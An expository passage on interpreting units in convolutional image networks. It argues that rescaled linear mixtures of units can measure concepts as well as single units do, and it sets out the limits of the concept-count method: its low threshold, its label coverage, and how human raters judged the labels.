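The symmetry group also allows meaningful mixtures of units. A mixture with fixed coefficients fails the test, because rescaling moves the direction (1, 1) to another direction, but the coefficients can be adjusted along with the weights. If h₁ + h₂ measures a concept and rescaling doubles the second unit's activity, then h₁ + ½h₂, computed from the new activity, measures the same concept on every input. A linear classifier fitted to the new activity by ordinary least squares makes this adjustment automatically. A claim about a direction found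 this way can be as well defined as a claim about a single unit.

The concept counts use a low threshold, a ratio of 0.04, so a unit can pass even if most of the area it marks lies outside the concept. However, the networks kept the same order by number of detectors at other thresholds. The counts leave out responses to anything absent from the list of labels. When people judged the labels for the last convolutional layer of the place-recognition network, they accepted 71% of the automatic ones, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. The method also measures only what a unit responds to, and deleting the unit can help show whether the network relies on that response.
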